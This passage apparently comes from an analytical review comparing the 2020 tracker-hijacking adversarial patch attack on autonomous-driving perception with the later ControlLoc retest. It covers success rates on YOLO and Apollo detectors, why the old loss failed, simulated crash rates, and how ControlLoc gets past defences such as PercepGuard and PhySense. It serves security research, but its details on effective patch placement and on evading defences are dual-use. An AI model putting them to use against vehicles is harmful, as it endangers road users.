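Jia and colleagues don't state outright in the ICLR paper that they assume the patch works, and their algorithm does run the detector on altered frames. But they report their results by the number of consecutive frames in which an adversarial example "can reliably fool the object detector", which takes the patch's success as given.

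Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the 2020 paper, the 2023 paper and *ControlLoc*, so at least one of the critics should know how the original tests worked, but this also means the retest is not an independent replication. Researchers introducing a new attack also have some incentive to make the old one look weak.

### The old patches on new detectors

For the digital retest, Ma and colleagues rebuilt the patch generator from the ICLR paper's appendix. They ran it on 20 Berkeley Deep Drive clips, ten for each scenario, against YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Apollo's detector and YOLOX, a newer detector of a different design. Apollo's tracker processed the detectors' output. The team tried three values (0.1, 1 and 10) of the weight that balances erasing the true box against fabricating the false one, and three values of cov, the filter's noise setting.

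| Test | 2020 patch method | ControlLoc |
|---|---|---|
| Digital: YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Apollo's detector | 24.8% | 99.4% |
| Digital: YOLOX | 8.3% | 90% |
| Physical: 72 scenarios, Apollo's detector | 0% | 79% |

The old method's overall digital success rate is 20.69%. That matches 149 successes in 720 trials, and 720 is the number of trials needed to test 20 clips with every combination of four detectors, three weights and three noise settings. If the average does pool all the weights, it is lower than the rate an attacker could achieve by choosing the best one. Ma and colleagues found that a weight of 10 worked best. Even if all 149 successes had come at that weight, its success rate would be 62%, well below the original figure.

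In the physical test, Ma and colleagues gave the old method some extra help by setting its weight to 10 and adding expectation over transformation, which the 2020 paper had left to future work. They showed the patches on a 32-inch monitor at the back of a car, so the pattern could change between frames. A second car, with a camera set up like Apollo's, drove towards the monitor.

The 72 scenarios combined four positions to the side of the target car, six backgrounds and three light levels, with five videos of each. The old patches failed in all 360 videos. This is strong evidence that the published method doesn't work as a physical attack on Apollo's detector, but less direct evidence about YOLOv3, the detector in the original paper, which the physical test didn't include.

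### Why the old loss failed

The old method fails differently at low and high weights. At low weights, the vehicle disappears from the detector's output, so the attack becomes an ordinary hiding attack. At high weights, the true box hardly changes, or the detector reports several boxes. The confidence terms in the 2020 formula predict much the same. A weight of 0.1 tends to erase every candidate box near the target position, while a weight of 10 raises the confidence that best balances the terms to 0.91, which tends to keep all of those boxes. Ma and colleagues call the old selection of candidate boxes "crude".

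A second conflict is between the false box's position and the detector's confidence in it. The software that makes the patch changes the pixels in whatever direction reduces the total loss fastest. At the start, the detector gives almost no confidence to a box in the false position, and small pixel changes barely affect that confidence but have more effect on the box's position and shape. The software therefore improves the placement of a box that the detector then discards for low confidence.

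Putting more weight on confidence doesn't solve this. When Ma and colleagues added up their own versions of the loss terms with fixed weights, the false box's confidence barely improved until the weight on confidence reached about 1,000. At that weight, the box's position was so poorly optimised that the tracker would not match the box to the vehicle's track. The 2020 formula is even less flexible, because its single adjustable weight raises or lowers the whole fabricating loss, which includes both the false box's position and its confidence.

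The 2023 paper also reports that the confidence loss stays almost flat at first and then falls steeply within a few dozen steps. A weight that suits the first part of the process is therefore unlikely to suit the second, and ControlLoc doesn't rely on a fixed weighted sum.

Some of the gap between the two methods may come from patch placement rather than the loss. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues put ControlLoc patches on the back of the vehicle. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when they chose the spot carefully and 20% of the time, about the old method's average, when the spot was random. They list random placement among the faults of earlier attacks. The 2020 paper used a small area marked by hand, and the comparison between the two attacks doesn't separate the effect of placement from that of the loss.

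### The weakness in the tracker

The retest contradicts Jia and colleagues' claim that their patches could make a detector misplace a vehicle's box. But ControlLoc's own results are the best evidence so far that a tracker loses a vehicle when its box is misplaced, because in ControlLoc's tests a detector produced the false boxes from altered images.

Ma and colleagues tested ControlLoc with the four detectors, four trackers and two collections of driving video, Berkeley Deep Drive and KITTI. The average success rate was 98.1%, and a successful attack took 2.8 frames on average. That is close to the two to three frames in the 2020 paper, which used the same success criterion.

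These results also extend the original claim to other trackers. Ma and colleagues tested BoT-SORT, ByteTrack and StrongSORT as well as Apollo's tracker, without tailoring the patches to any of them. Apollo's tracker was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 96.9% and an average of 3.2 frames.

The attack succeeded against StrongSORT in 97.5% of trials and needed an average of 2.5 frames, fewer than against any other tracker. StrongSORT adjusts its noise setting to the detector's confidence in each box, which might limit the influence of a doubtful box. Ma and colleagues credit this feature with making the tracker somewhat more robust, but these results show that the benefit was very small.

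The design that makes hijacking possible is common. Ma and colleagues looked at the 15 highest-ranked trackers with public code on MOT17, a standard tracking benchmark, and found that 87% wait for several detections before creating a track and keep unmatched tracks for a while.

ControlLoc requires less information about the tracker than the 2020 attack did. The attacker must know how much overlap the tracker requires for a match, but doesn't have to read the tracks the victim's car currently holds, a requirement that Pan and colleagues had identified as an obstacle. The attacker still needs full knowledge of the detector, and Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker can film the road in advance.

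In the physical test, ControlLoc's success rate was 87% on cloudy days, 77% in sunshine, which made the screen look dim, and 73% at night, when the screen caused glare. Move-in attacks succeeded in 87% of videos and move-out attacks in about 71%. Ma and colleagues ran the experiments in a controlled area with little traffic and did not try the attack on a commercial driving system. They acknowledge that adversarial attacks have generally had little effect on such systems.

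### From a false track to a crash

To estimate how the attack would affect the whole driving system, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in LGSVL, a driving simulator, with other vehicles, pedestrians, rain and fog. They measured how far and how fast the hijacked tracks had moved in the physical test and fed that movement into Apollo, rather than showing the simulated car any patches. They did ten runs for each scenario at a range of speeds. Without the attack, the car had no collisions or unnecessary emergency stops.

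The paper gives two sets of results for the attack. According to the abstract, the car crashed in 72.5% of move-out runs and made an unnecessary emergency stop in 96.3% of move-in runs. These average 84.4%, the figure in the introduction and conclusion. The results section instead gives 72.1% for move-out attacks and 82.9% for move-in, an average of 77.5%. Almost all of the difference is in the emergency-stop rate, and the paper doesn't explain it. The lower figures are safer to cite because they come with the description of the experiment.

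Move-out attacks generally worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car might not reach the vehicle ahead before the effect wore off. Move-in attacks worked less well at higher speeds, because the car could pass the parked vehicle before the false track had moved far enough to trigger braking.

The collision rate is surprisingly high given how quickly a tracker recovers. With Apollo's settings, the vehicle ahead should have a new track about 0.13 seconds after the detector finds it again, and even at 70 km/h the car behind travels less than 3 metres in that time. The result depends heavily on how long the simulated vehicle was missing from the planner's input, which the description of the simulation doesn't give. The simulation also starts from a successful hijack, so the 72% is not the chance that an attacker with a monitor would cause a crash.

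### Other routes to the same weakness

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022), by Raymond Muller and colleagues, introduced AttrackZone, a physical attack on Siamese trackers, which follow a single object by comparing its appearance with each new image. According to a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, AttrackZone projects its pattern into the scene, which usually limits it to night-time. They also knew of no driving system that used a Siamese tracker directly. AttrackZone shows that a tracker can be hijacked in the physical world, but it doesn't show this for the kind of tracker in the 2020 paper, which follows many objects at once.

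Zhou and colleagues also attacked multiple object tracking. Their F&F attack removes the original detections and adds false ones around where they were. Like tracker hijacking, it combines a missed detection with a false one, but it alters the input image digitally instead of using a patch on a vehicle.

*PapMOT*, presented at the ECCV computer-vision conference in 2024, describes patches for attacking multiple object tracking both digitally and physically. It characterises earlier attacks on these trackers as digital attacks that add noise to an image's pixels and are "ineffective in physical scenarios". Jia and colleagues' attack doesn't quite fit that description, because it changed only a patch, but its 0% result in the retest is consistent with the claim that earlier attacks were ineffective.

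### Defences

A defence could clean the image before the detector receives it. Ma and colleagues tested five common methods of doing this, including JPEG compression and added noise, on Apollo's detector and tracker. Only median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, helped at all. It worked best when strong, but strong blur also made the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

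Other defences check whether a tracked object behaves plausibly. PercepGuard compares how an object moves with the class the detector gave it, so it would flag a "person" that moves like a car. ControlLoc got past it in 98.8% of trials. With no defence, the attack had succeeded in 97.5% to 98.8% of trials on the same collection of clips, depending on the tracker. PercepGuard made practically no difference because the hijacked track belongs to a car and still moves like one.

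PhySense uses more evidence, including an object's fixed features, its behaviour and its interactions with other objects. The attack got past PhySense in 89% of trials. The patch barely changes how the car looks, and pulling into a lane is normal behaviour for a car.

VOGUES failed for a different reason. It compares an object's track with a separate estimate of the object's pose, and its developers had evaluated it only on attacks against single-object trackers. When Ma and colleagues applied it to multiple objects, it raised false alarms in an average of 95% of ordinary cases, too many for use in a car. This happened because it often matched a pose to the wrong track. Ma and colleagues still consider consistency checks promising if researchers can reduce these mismatches.

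They also argue, without testing it, that VisionGuard and PhyScout, two further systems that look for inconsistencies between frames, would fail because a hijacked track moves smoothly. This argument is less convincing because, in the worked example with a matching threshold of 0.3, the false box jumps by half the car's width in a single frame. For a car 1.8 metres wide filmed at 30 frames a second, that is a sideways speed of about 97 km/h. A check on sideways speed could in principle reject such a jump, although it would also have to allow for the normal jitter in a detector's boxes.

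Ma and colleagues suggest managing unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by giving each track a confidence score. Simply deleting unmatched tracks sooner would remove false tracks faster, but it would also make the older hiding attacks easier. Ma and colleagues leave to future work how stricter rules should handle ordinary detection errors.

Adding LiDAR can avoid this trade-off, because it measures distances with laser pulses, and a pattern on a screen doesn't change the shape of the car that reflects them. Apollo can process camera and LiDAR data separately and then merge the results, in which case the benefit depends on which sensor has priority. With the camera as the main sensor, the attack still caused a crash or an unnecessary stop in 76.8% of simulated runs, almost the same as without LiDAR. With LiDAR as the main sensor, the system could often correct the camera's error, though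 Ma and colleagues give no success rate for this setup. Other systems merge raw or partly processed data, and research that Ma and colleagues cite found that an attack on the camera alone can seriously degrade those too. Tesla's cars and OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, rely mainly on cameras and have no LiDAR to correct a hijacked track.
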